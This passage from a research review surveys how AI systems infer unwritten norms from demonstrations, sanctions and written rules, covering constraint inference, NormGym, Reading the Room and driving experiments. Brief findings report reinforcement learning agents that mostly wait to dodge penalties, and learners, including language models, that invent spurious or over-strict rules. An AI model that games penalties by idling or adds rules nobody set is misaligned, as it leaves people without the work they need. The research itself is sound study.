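A prohibition is therefore easy to detect only if it forbids something people would otherwise do. If the drivers had avoided the river road instead, a prohibition on it would have made the ten trips only 1.4 times more likely, because hardly anyone would have gone that way anyway. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, the algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so nobody had a reason to make that move.

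Papadimitriou and Li (2023) make a related point in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*. A learner can exactly recover limits that can be written as linear inequalities if it has enough varied examples and knows how many limits there are and when the expert was right up against them. Papadimitriou and Li call this prior knowledge a strong assumption. A learner couldn't infer a speed limit, for example, from a recording of a driver who was stuck in traffic for the whole journey and never reached it.

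The designer also has to restrict which prohibitions the algorithm can consider. If it may forbid any combination of places and actions, the best explanation is always that everything the experts didn't do is forbidden, and from ten trips to a depot it would infer that most of the city is off limits. Scobee and Sastry avoided this by considering only simple prohibitions, one at a time. When they recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, the algorithm found the obstacle but also marked three other spots as forbidden.

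Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the idea to tasks with too many situations to list. In their cartoon example, two bridges lead to a goal and a lion sits on the shorter one. The simulator doesn't include the lion, so an agent trained there to arrive quickly takes the shorter bridge and would be eaten in the real world. An agent that also watches an expert take the longer bridge can infer that something is wrong with the shorter one, even if it never learns about the lion.

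Their method trains a neural network to score every combination of situation and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed), with a penalty for forbidding more than the demonstrations require. They then tested the inferred constraints on other agents. Constraints learned from one simulated robot still worked for a robot with a different body and task, and for a copy of the original with two disabled legs. Two rival methods forbade so much that these robots could no longer do their tasks. This test is useful for norms too, because the norm about the school road should also apply to a driver with a different van and destination.

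All of this depends on knowing the goal. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers generally assume a known reward because different combinations of rewards and constraints could explain the same demonstrations. If the designer's reward left out fuel use, and the experts avoided a steep hill to save fuel, the algorithm might well infer that the hill is forbidden.

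Scobee and Sastry's method also requires every demonstration to obey the prohibition. Good drivers sometimes cross a solid line to pass a stopped van. A single recorded crossing removes "never cross a solid line" from the candidate rules, even though the same drivers otherwise follow it. The algorithm could still learn "never cross a solid line unless something is blocking the lane", but only if someone had included blocked lanes among the features. It also cannot infer that tailgating is wrong if every recorded driver does it.

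### Constraints that allow exceptions

Researchers have relaxed that requirement. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between hard and soft constraints. Each action has a cost c, and the policy π must keep its expected total cost within a budget ε:

E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ ε

With a budget of zero and no negative costs, the constraint is hard, meaning that no trip may include a forbidden action. With a larger budget it is soft, and some trips may exceed the budget as long as the average cost per trip does not. For example, if crossing the line costs 1 and the budget is 0.02, a driver may cross about twice in a hundred trips.

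A soft constraint can therefore allow for drivers who sometimes cross the line, but the budget doesn't specify which two trips. A driver who crosses twice on a whim satisfies it as well as one who crosses twice to get past a stopped van. A constraint that depends on the circumstances would do better. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a motorway, where a small gap may be acceptable in slow, heavy traffic but not at speed in bad weather.

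A constraint can also be probabilistic. In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) suggest describing a lane change by the share of people who would judge it safe. This suits unwritten norms because competent people often disagree about particular cases.

Nobody knows the true share of people who would approve of a manoeuvre, so their method represents the uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve over all possible shares from 0 to 1. If nine out of ten people asked approve, and every share was considered equally likely beforehand, one can be 90% confident that at least 69% of all people would approve. If 90 out of 100 approve, the figure is 85%. The method uses these lower bounds, so it is cautious with little data and becomes more permissive as the data grows.

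This also lets the user tell when there are too few demonstrations. The user chooses a confidence level and a performance level, and the algorithm infers a constraint that should, with that confidence, be at least as strict as the real one. If no policy can obey the constraint and still reach the chosen performance level, the user needs to collect more demonstrations.

The method uses a neural network to compare each manoeuvre with the recorded ones and estimate how much support they give it. It assumes that the experts always respected the constraint, so if they tailgate, more recordings will make the system more confident that tailgating is acceptable. The confidence level accounts for the risk of having too little data, but not for having the wrong demonstrators.

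### Why the same behaviour fits several explanations

The ten trips to the depot gave overwhelming evidence for a prohibition, but only when the alternative was that the drivers didn't mind the school road at all. Suppose instead that nothing is forbidden and the drivers strongly dislike that road, which lowers its reward from −4 to −9.

| | No constraint | School road forbidden | School road costs 5 more |
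|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the school road | 0.705 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Probability of the ring road | 0.259 | 0.881 | 0.867 |
| Probability of the river road | 0.035 | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Probability that ten trips all avoid the school road | 0.000005 | 1 | 0.85 |

The probability that none of the ten trips uses the school road is 0.85 under a strong dislike and 1 under a prohibition, so the trips favour the prohibition by less than 1.2 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 187 trips without the school road, or about 28,000 if the dislike added a penalty of 10 instead of 5.

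The difference matters when something unusual happens. If a flood made the other two routes very slow, drivers who merely disliked the school road would use it, while drivers who regarded it as forbidden would not. Ordinary recordings seldom include such events, so they rarely show whether drivers dislike the road or consider it forbidden.

The drivers might have other reasons. They may wrongly believe that the road closes in the afternoon. They may have learned to take the ring road from whoever trained them and never reconsidered. Or their vans may be too long for them to steer around the bend outside the school. So a reward, a constraint, a belief, a habit or a lack of skill could each produce the same ten trips. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether anyone could tell from the available data which explanation is correct.

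Changing the circumstances would help separate these explanations. A manager could tell the drivers that the road is open, give them shorter vans or hire someone who trained elsewhere. If the reason is a norm about children, the drivers should go back to the school road during the summer holidays.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the problem mathematically. It notes that the ambiguity may not matter if a system only needs to imitate, since any reward that produces the right behaviour will do, but that it does matter when the aim is to find out what a person really wants. A system that has to apply a norm in a new situation is closer to the second case, because two rewards that produce the same behaviour on every recorded trip can lead to different behaviour in the flood.

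Any inference from behaviour to reward also needs a model of how people turn what they want into what they do. The maximum-entropy formula is one such model, and it can include a number β for how reliably people choose the better option:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ))

The route example used β = 1. If the drivers are more erratic and β is 0.5, the same ten trips favour a prohibition over no prohibition by about 2,700 to 1 instead of 200,000 to 1. The strength of the evidence depends on an assumption about the drivers' competence. Skalse and Abate argue that every model of how people make choices will be wrong to some extent. For example, most assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, while studies of behaviour suggest that people put extra weight on the immediate future.

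More varied data removes some of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite earlier work that found that combining observations from several environments narrows down the possible rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) adds that different kinds of data, such as demonstrations and people's comparisons between two courses of action, may each supply information the others lack.

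Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity that observing behaviour in more environments cannot remove. They treat a person's policy as the product of a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into action and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

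A driver who tailgates may value safety but misjudge stopping distances, or may value arriving early and knowingly accept the risk. The driver could even want to crash but plan so badly that it never happens. Each pair of reward and planner produces exactly the same driving in all conditions. Tailgating is a mistake by the driver's own standards in the first case and a considered choice in the second, so an observer who cannot distinguish these cases cannot tell a bad habit from a justified deviation.

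Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour favours absurd explanations over realistic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Any pair of planner and reward is enough to work out the person's policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. In one, the reward is zero and the planner produces the same policy whatever the reward. Another rewards the person for doing exactly what they did. A realistic account of human aims and biases takes a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as with the driver who wants to crash, adds almost nothing to the length.

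The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct explanation happens to be short. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs some normative assumptions (about what people value or when they are being irrational) that it cannot get from observation alone. They note that people often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

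### Inferring a norm from a group

It helps to assume that people share norms but have their own desires. Suppose that one driver in five has some private reason to avoid the school road. The probability that ten unrelated drivers all do is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten avoid it, they probably have a common reason, which might be a norm or might be a shared dislike of the road's speed bumps.

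Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, used this assumption to model how people work out the norms of an unfamiliar place. Imagine a foreign cafeteria with a rack for used trays. A customer called Bailey leaves a tray on the table, and another customer, Casey, asks Bailey to take it back. In a Bayesian model, the observer starts with a probability that a norm exists and updates it after each event:

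P(norm | event) ∝ P(event | norm) × P(norm)

Suppose the observer starts with a 0.5 probability that the norm exists, and that customers leave their trays 10% of the time if it does and 50% of the time if it doesn't. After Bailey leaves the tray, the probability falls to 0.17. Suppose also that onlookers object 50% of the time if the norm exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't. After Casey objects, the probability rises to 0.67. The observer is now more confident that the norm exists than at the start, although nobody has returned a tray.

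Tan and Ong put this story, and a similar one about littering, to 200 people in the United States. Participants' belief in the norm fell after the violation and rose again after the objection. Models that included both norms and desires predicted these judgements well, and a model with norms alone did much worse. Tan and Ong couldn't settle exactly how people think norms and desires interact, because a different model fitted each story best.

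A demonstration-based method would have counted Bailey's tray as evidence that leaving trays is fine and ignored Casey's objection, which is a sanction. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built artificial agents that learn from sanctions. Each agent could see every sanction in its group, learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and had a built-in motivation to punish whatever the group punished. Norms emerged, and the researchers studied when those norms benefited the group.

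In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) scaled up the Bayesian approach without sanctions. In a simulated world where agents pick apples and clean a river, a newcomer watched three experienced agents and tracked the probability of each of 68 candidate rules. Some were prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and others were obligations, such as paying the agent who cleans the river. The newcomer assumed that the others all followed the same rules while pursuing their own interests. It learned most of the real rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error from sanctions need millions.

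The newcomer also inferred many rules that didn't exist. For example, the experienced agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became very dirty, and the newcomer inferred that moving around while the river was very dirty was forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". An observer could make the same mistake about the drivers who never take the river road. The newcomer also tended to miss a rule that did exist. Farmers were obliged to pay the cleaners, but they had to chase a cleaner to do it and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer that they had no such duty.

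Sanctions could help with both mistakes. If an agent does something others never do and nobody objects, it probably isn't forbidden. If others rebuke a farmer for failing to pay, the duty to pay is probably real.

In their last experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three newcomers together with no experienced agents to watch. The newcomers tried out rules, observed each other and came to agree on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. The agents had a built-in reluctance to break any norm they believed in, which probably kept the useless ones going. Self-driving cars might settle on pointless conventions in a similar way if they learned road manners mainly from each other.

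These methods are limited by their list of candidate rules, because a learner cannot infer a rule that isn't on the list. Language models may help. Oldenburg and Tan suggest writing norms in plain language and using a language model to judge whether behaviour complies with them, or to estimate in advance which norms are likely. A language model could probably generate the rule "don't drive past the school when the children are coming out" without anyone defining a feature for it. That would make the list longer, but the learner would still need evidence to choose from it.

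### What evidence could separate a justified deviation from a bad habit

Crossing the line to pass a van is a justified deviation and tailgating is a bad habit, but the two look alike in a driving record. Telling them apart requires evidence from situations or sources where justified deviations and bad habits would differ.

One possible test is to remove the reason for the departure. A driver who crosses the line because of the van should stay in lane when there is no van, and should wait behind the van when a lorry is coming the other way. If the driver crosses regardless, the behaviour looks like a habit. But passing this test isn't enough, because a bad habit can also depend on circumstances, as it does for the many drivers who tailgate only when they are late.

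Another approach is to correct the driver's beliefs. Someone who tailgates because they underestimate stopping distances may drop back after trying an emergency stop on a test track. Someone who passes stopped vans will probably keep doing so after learning all the relevant facts. An observer who sees the behaviour before and after the correction has evidence about the planner as well as the reward, though a driver may know the facts and still find the habit hard to break.

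The most direct evidence is what competent people think of the behaviour when they have time to consider it. Suppose reviewers watch a recording, without knowing whether the trip ended in a crash. Suppose also that 80% of reviewers would defend a justified deviation and 20% would defend a bad habit. If four out of five reviewers defend what the driver did, the odds shift towards a justified deviation by a factor of

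(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 64

Five opinions can therefore do what a million more miles of recordings could not, but the calculation holds only if the reviewers judge independently. If they all tailgate on the way to work, they may excuse it for the same reason, and five opinions are then little better than one. It would help to choose reviewers from different places and have them judge strangers' driving instead of their own. They could also compare two ways of handling the same situation, to show whether they think departing from the rule was better than following it or merely forgivable.

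Using these judgements means assuming that careful reflection by competent people is the right standard. Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs a normative assumption of this kind. Recordings cannot confirm the assumption or determine who counts as competent, so designers have to settle both questions before the learner can use the reviews.

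## Controlled tests in which the hidden rule is known

An experimenter can avoid the question of who counts as competent by inventing a rule for a simulated world. Some agents are given the rule, while the learner can only watch them or join in. The experimenter then compares the learner's behaviour, and sometimes its written version of the rule, with the real one. No other evidence about norm learning has a known right answer. If a car trained on recordings of ordinary driving keeps well back from lorries, nobody can be sure whether it has learned the drivers' norm or something else that produces similar behaviour.

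The quickest route to the goal must break the planted rule. Otherwise, a learner that knows nothing about the rule will still get a perfect score.

### Planted constraints for robots and cars

Researchers working on constraint inference had no shared tests until 2022, when *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a set. Five of the tests use simulated machines, such as a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah. It earns reward for the distance it covers and moves backwards more easily than forwards, so the hidden rule bars it from an area behind it. Two more tests put a simulated car among recorded traffic on German motorways, where the rule is either a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or a minimum gap of 20 metres.

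Because nobody knows exactly which constraints human drivers obey, the researchers produced the demonstrations by training a program that was given the rule and keeping only the runs in which it complied. They also tried a more realistic gap of 60 metres, which is the usual two-second recommendation at the recordings' average speed of about 30 metres per second, but even the program given this rule often left the road to keep that distance. The "right answer" in such a test is only what the experimenter chose, and the 20-metre rule allows a gap of two-thirds of a second, which most people would call tailgating.

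The benchmark compares four methods. A classifier method learns to distinguish the expert's runs from the learner's and forbids behavior that scores as unlike the expert's. An adversarial method uses a similar score to reduce the learner's reward directly. The maximum-entropy method is the one Anwar and colleagues developed. A new variational method considers a range of possible constraints instead of choosing one. The table gives the share of test runs in which each method's policy broke the hidden rule.

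| Test | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Motorway, speed limit | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Motorway, minimum gap | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The adversarial method had the lowest violation rates on the motorway, but it drove off the road far more often than the others. A policy can avoid breaking a rule by failing at the task, so the benchmark also measures the reward a policy collects without a violation. On both measures together, the variational method generally did best, though no method was best in every setting.

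The researchers then made the expert act at random some of the time, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its demonstrations broke the rule. The learners broke it more often too. The maximum-entropy method held up best, but it also did much worse at 80%. The expert's violations were random. A bad habit such as tailgating would probably be harder to filter out, because the demonstrators would all break the rule in the same way.

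Random disturbances in the simulated physics did less harm, and the methods tolerated them until they became large. Moderate disturbances even led two of the methods to infer stricter constraints, which reduced violations.

A method could behave well without finding the hidden rule. On a grid of 49 squares, where the researchers could draw the inferred and planted constraints side by side, most of the methods moved much as the expert did, but the constraints they inferred differed markedly from the planted ones and usually forbade too much. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) concludes that such methods learn a wider set, which contains every state from which the system can no longer avoid a failure. For a car, that set would include states in which it is moving too fast to brake before hitting an obstacle.

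Later tests used human demonstrators. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), people controlled simulated vehicles with a keyboard for 40 recorded runs of each of four tasks. The demonstrators never incurred any safety cost, the penalty for breaking a planted rule. On a task that involved steering past obstacles to a goal, the average cost was 62.6 for the maximum-entropy method in its best configuration and 63.0 for the variational method. Policies trained in the same way without any constraint averaged 61.0 and 57.2, so inferring a constraint did not lower the cost. The variational method did much better on a task with a simple boundary, where it cut the cost from 409 to 5.5. On two tasks that involved handling objects, it kept the cost fairly low but failed to do the task.

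Papadopoulos and Vouros got more consistent results with a method that does not infer the constraint. It steers the learner towards states that resemble those in the demonstrations and teaches it to return to them after straying. This lowered the constraint cost by 30% to 92% compared with an unconstrained policy, but it also gave up much of the reward and never reached the human score of zero.

Demonstrators may also obey the same rule while wanting different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* separates the constraints that experts share from their individual preferences. Its method predicted behaviour better than earlier methods on a standard grid-world test.

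### NormGym: a newcomer among strangers

In constraint inference, the learner sees only what the experts do. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plants rules in a simulated community where violations also lead to visible sanctions. A newcomer enters a café, drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Most of the other agents know a hidden norm and follow it, but one doesn't know it, so the newcomer can see the norm broken. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears over it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation it commits and gains 10 for each goal it reaches.

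The researchers wrote 50 norms in four families. Access norms limit where agents may go, for example by requiring everyone to leave by the left door. Procedure norms limit how or when agents move, such as only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, which may have to bend or zigzag. Allocation norms divide resources among agents, so those in orange shirts might have to use one door and those in green another.

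All of these norms are deliberately arbitrary. Li and colleagues call them "silly rules", a term from earlier research for rules that a group enforces although nothing else depends on them. A language model trained on text about cafés will predict that customers queue, but it cannot have learned from that text that this queue zigzags to the left.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. The researchers tell it that a social norm may apply, explain the red cross and ask it to work out the norm. At each step it chooses a move and writes down its current hypothesis. The researchers then fix its last hypothesis and run new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without violating the norm.

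Four of the seven language models tested were small open-weight models that almost never succeeded. The table shows the success rates of the other three and the best human results.

| Norms | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 88% |
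| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 67% |
| All, in the café | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 88% |
| All, in a new place | 51.3% | 40.7% | 16.7% | 88% |

The human figures show that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, and the researchers counted only the best performance on each norm.

The models had little trouble with the errands themselves, and Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. Reinforcement learning agents did much worse, succeeding at most 12.7% of the time after training on a single norm for a million steps. They spent more than half of their steps waiting, perhaps because an agent that stands still is rarely penalized.

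Li and colleagues describe a competent newcomer as one who both complies with norms and enforces them. However, their newcomer can only move or wait, so it cannot sanction anybody, and the test does not score enforcement. The nearest measure comes from a training experiment in which a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, judged whether another agent's next move would break the norm. Half the moves did. On norms it had not trained on, the model's accuracy rose from 53.4% before training to 79.9% afterwards. Training on judgements alone left its success rate in the full test at zero, while training on judgements and actions together raised it to 13.7%.

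### How the models went wrong

The models' hypotheses improved most after the newcomer broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent break it, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesized that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this hypothesis for 56 steps, during which other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. The simulator marked every violation, so a single unmarked move of this kind was enough to refute the hypothesis, although the instructions did not spell that out. The model revised the hypothesis only when it received a penalty itself.

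Part of this weakness may come from how the test handled memory. The prompt listed the ten latest steps and up to five earlier steps at which the newcomer had received a penalty. A cross over another agent appeared only in the current image, so the model had to mention it in its notes to remember it. Most people who took the test reported relying on what others did, or equally on that and their own mistakes.

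The stronger models also inferred rules that didn't exist, as the newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's simulation had done. Of the separate rules in Opus 5's final hypotheses, 43% were spurious and another 29% only restated the task. For one norm, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added rules about an exit route and several areas to avoid. Such extra rules may be harmless in a café, but a self-driving car that invented them could make driving very difficult for the people behind it.

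To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was only imitating the other agents, the researchers took eight norms it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms. It did worse on the other two, which both put a door off limits, and on one of these it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and right of way.

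### Reading the Room: sanctions that explain nothing

Real sanctions are often vaguer than a red cross. People stop replying, and the offender has to guess why. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a group of language models that discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two established members share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden norm about how to write. When a newcomer breaks the norm, they reply "No response." The newcomer is a small model that gets more questions right when it can read the others' reasoning, so it has a reason to learn the norm.

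Some of the 48 norms require a particular symbol or number of paragraphs, and others require an invented word, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer works through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion on each. Early on, it mostly watches the established members talk to each other, and later it mostly takes part. The researchers measured how often its messages followed the norm and how many questions it answered correctly.

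Giving the newcomer a record of the last ten discussions was not enough. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a version of Claude Sonnet, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. They then added a second model, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's draft before it went out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match the established members' transcripts.
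- Infer + Edit first describes the norm in words, then applies the description.
- Theory of Mind keeps notes on what each member seems to believe and expect.
- Contrastive compares messages that the members answered with messages that they refused.

All four designs helped, and the simplest, Direct Edit, helped most. It followed the norm in 61% of cases on average, without ever stating the rule. Infer + Edit's results depended heavily on the model. It followed the norm in 63% of cases with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B, perhaps because a wrong description spoils every later edit.

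Success also depended on the type of norm. Models followed norms that required adding a symbol or a fixed phrase 61% of the time, compared with 17% for norms that required using a word an exact number of times. Some of the failures on exact counts may be counting errors, since a model can learn that it must write "true" exactly twice and still write it three times. Other differences were unrelated to the rule's difficulty. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but did so less than 2% of the time when the required word was "zorbax".

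### Copying the habit along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members personal habits that nobody enforced. One member might add a star to every message, for example, and another might often use the word "side". The newcomer should have copied only the norm, but the combinations of module and model that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module described it as requiring a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The two designs that took sanctions into account, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied somewhat fewer habits but did not solve the problem.

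Young children also copy pointless actions, but research that Wynn and colleagues cite found that they do so less when copying is burdensome. The researchers therefore made copying a burden for the newcomer by limiting its messages to 200 words and giving the established members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models went on copying regardless of the burden. Both measures may also have fallen because the sonnets cluttered the transcripts and made the norm harder to spot.

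These results are consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol mostly ignoring irrelevant habits in the café. It is a much stronger model than those behind the modules, and the researchers chose norms that it had already mastered. The café also provides better evidence, because a red cross marks one move by one agent, while a refusal applies to a whole message. The café newcomer can also learn from an agent that keeps breaking the norm. In the discussion group, the established members always comply, so the newcomer sees a sanction only when it breaks the norm itself.

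It could still have found the answer by experiment. If it had left out the star and the others had replied anyway, it would have known that the star didn't matter. A driving system could run similar experiments in a simulator with human reviewers, though not by driving discourteously on a public road.

Neither test includes a harmful habit, though copying a harmless one is a mild version of learning to tailgate. In both tests, the right answer is whatever the group enforces, so a learner would get full marks even for adopting a dangerous practice such as the air traffic supervisors' crowded landings.

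### Whether arbitrary rules are a fair test

Most professional norms have reasons. Programmers reuse an existing helper function partly because two copies of the same code tend to drift apart, and a language model's training data probably contains that argument many times. A model that cannot work out the rule for a zigzag queue might still follow programming norms well, so its score on silly rules could be a poor predictor of its performance at work.

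Making the hidden rule arbitrary ensures that a model can't recall it from its training text. If a model reuses a project's existing helper function, an examiner can't tell whether it learned that norm from the project's maintainers or already knew it from training. The difference matters when a project departs from common practice. For example, the maintainers may be planning to remove the old helper and want new code to avoid it. A model that relies on recall will reuse the helper anyway, while one that notices what the maintainers accept and reject can learn to avoid it. Many professional conventions are also arbitrary, such as how a project names its files.

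This reply is stronger for some norms than for others. Wynn and colleagues based 38 of their 48 norms on a published set of instructions for testing language models, so the models may well have seen similar instructions in training. But they could not have recalled which one this group enforced. They still did better with some words and symbols than with others, which suggests that their training affected the scores.

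Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different abilities. Tests with silly rules can measure whether a learner finds out what a group enforces, but not whether it understands what a norm is for. A learner needs that understanding to know when breaking a norm is justified. A driver crosses the solid line to pass a stopped van because the reason for the line doesn't apply there. A ban on the café's bottom door has no reason behind it, so no situation can make breaking it sensible.

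An experimenter could plant an invented reason along with the rule. Suppose the floor near the bottom door is too weak for more than one person, and the newcomer can discover this. A newcomer that has learned only the ban will always avoid the door, while one that has also learned the reason might use the door when the café is empty and the other doors are stuck.

### A norm that nobody planted

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, studied a norm that people brought with them, so the researchers did not know the rule in advance. They had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50 points. After a collision, the car's player ends with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.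 The researchers recorded 3,456 games, each lasting about six seconds, and looked for what distinguished the good ones from the bad.

They found three principles. The first is that the outcome should become predictable early. They measured this by the entropy of a forecast over the three possible outcomes, which are pedestrian first, car first and collision:

h = −Σ p log₂ p

If all three outcomes are equally likely, h is 1.58. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, h is 0.57. In good games h fell quickly, but in games that ended in a collision it stayed high until late in the game.

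The second principle is that one player should press ahead while the other gives way. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for complete selfishness to 90° for complete altruism. In good games, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. The third principle is that the player with the better position or speed should usually go first.

The researchers put these principles into the instructions for five language models. They then trained a small, fast policy to imitate one of the models so that it could play against people in real time. Its games had a total score nearly four times as high as those of a policy trained the same way without the principles, and 43% higher than games between two people. The total with the three principles was only 12% higher than when the model was simply told to avoid collisions.

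Yang and colleagues also trained policies to imitate the recorded players directly. In games among the artificial players, none did as well as the policy with the principles. The one trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training data included no recoveries from bad starts, a familiar problem in behavioural cloning. The researchers conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. That is a lot to infer from small networks and a few thousand short games, especially as the researchers found their principles in the same recordings.

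The scores show that the three principles help two players coordinate, but not that the policy follows the same norm as people. It scored 43% higher than people did, and a policy that had learned exactly their norm would presumably have scored about the same.

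## Driving experiments that compare human examples, written rules and self-play

Researchers can train a driving policy on human examples, written traffic rules or constraints inferred from recorded traffic, or through self-play, in which the policy practises among copies of itself. Each method produces some conventions and misses others. The experiments use different simulators and count violations differently, so their percentages are not comparable.

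### Examples first, then written rules

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, combined examples with rules. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, and produces driving controls as well as a written explanation. The researchers first fine-tuned such a model on about 20,000 images of expert driving in the simulator CARLA. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on three parts of the UK Highway Code, which they had translated into logical rules:

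- Rule 125 requires a speed that suits the road, the weather and the people nearby.
- Rule 126 requires enough distance to stop if the vehicle in front does.
- Rule H, the hierarchy of road users, requires the car to slow down for pedestrians and cyclists who have priority.

For each image, the model proposed four possible actions, and a simple model of the car's motion predicted where each would lead. An action scored +1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it broke. The reward was roughly the average of these scores, minus a penalty for differing from the expert's action.

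The table shows the share of relevant images in which the model broke each rule, calculated from the paper's average scores. The last column gives results for the best of three versions of the reinforcement learning.

| Rule | After examples only | After the rule reward |
|---|---|---|
| 125, safe speed | 4% | 0% |
| 126, following distance | 13% | 10% |
| H, giving way | 100% | 0% |

Examples alone taught the model to drive at a safe speed in most conditions, but on roads labelled icy it complied only 44% of the time until it had the rule reward. It learned to give way only in the second stage. Violations of Rule 126, which covers spacing, fluctuated between about 8% and 16% throughout training. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the rule's dependence on what other vehicles do.

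This is weaker evidence about human examples than it looks, because the expert was a program. It followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. It may never have slowed for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, in which case the model had no example of this to copy. The model also imitated the expert poorly after the first stage, with an average throttle error of 47% of the full range. The second stage cut this to 19%, so better imitation might also have fixed some of the failures.

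Dagda and colleagues also retrained the model without Rule H in the reward, and it broke that rule only 6.1% of the time. Taken at face value, this means the model learned most of its yielding from the other rules and the pull towards the expert. However, the 6.1% may be a share of all test images, while the 100% is a share of only those where the rule applied. The figures for Rule 126 show a similar discrepancy, with 5.9% in this comparison and 10% in the table.

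All three rules favour slowing down, and the reward did not count reaching a destination. The best version braked in 39% of straight-driving cases, compared with about 30% for the other two. The test scored short predictions from recorded images, so it could not show whether such a car would hold up traffic.

### Written rules without examples

In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) used rules to train a driving policy, without having it imitate drivers. They expressed three German motorway rules in a formal logic that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule, as well as whether it has broken it. A network learned to predict future compliance, and a planner used its predictions to choose a path.

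One rule required the car to be in the right-hand lane at a no-overtaking sign. The network began to favour moving right about 70 metres before the sign, while a planner that only checked the rule at the time did so at 50 metres. The network had more trouble with a rule against driving faster than traffic on the left, which depends on several vehicles at once.

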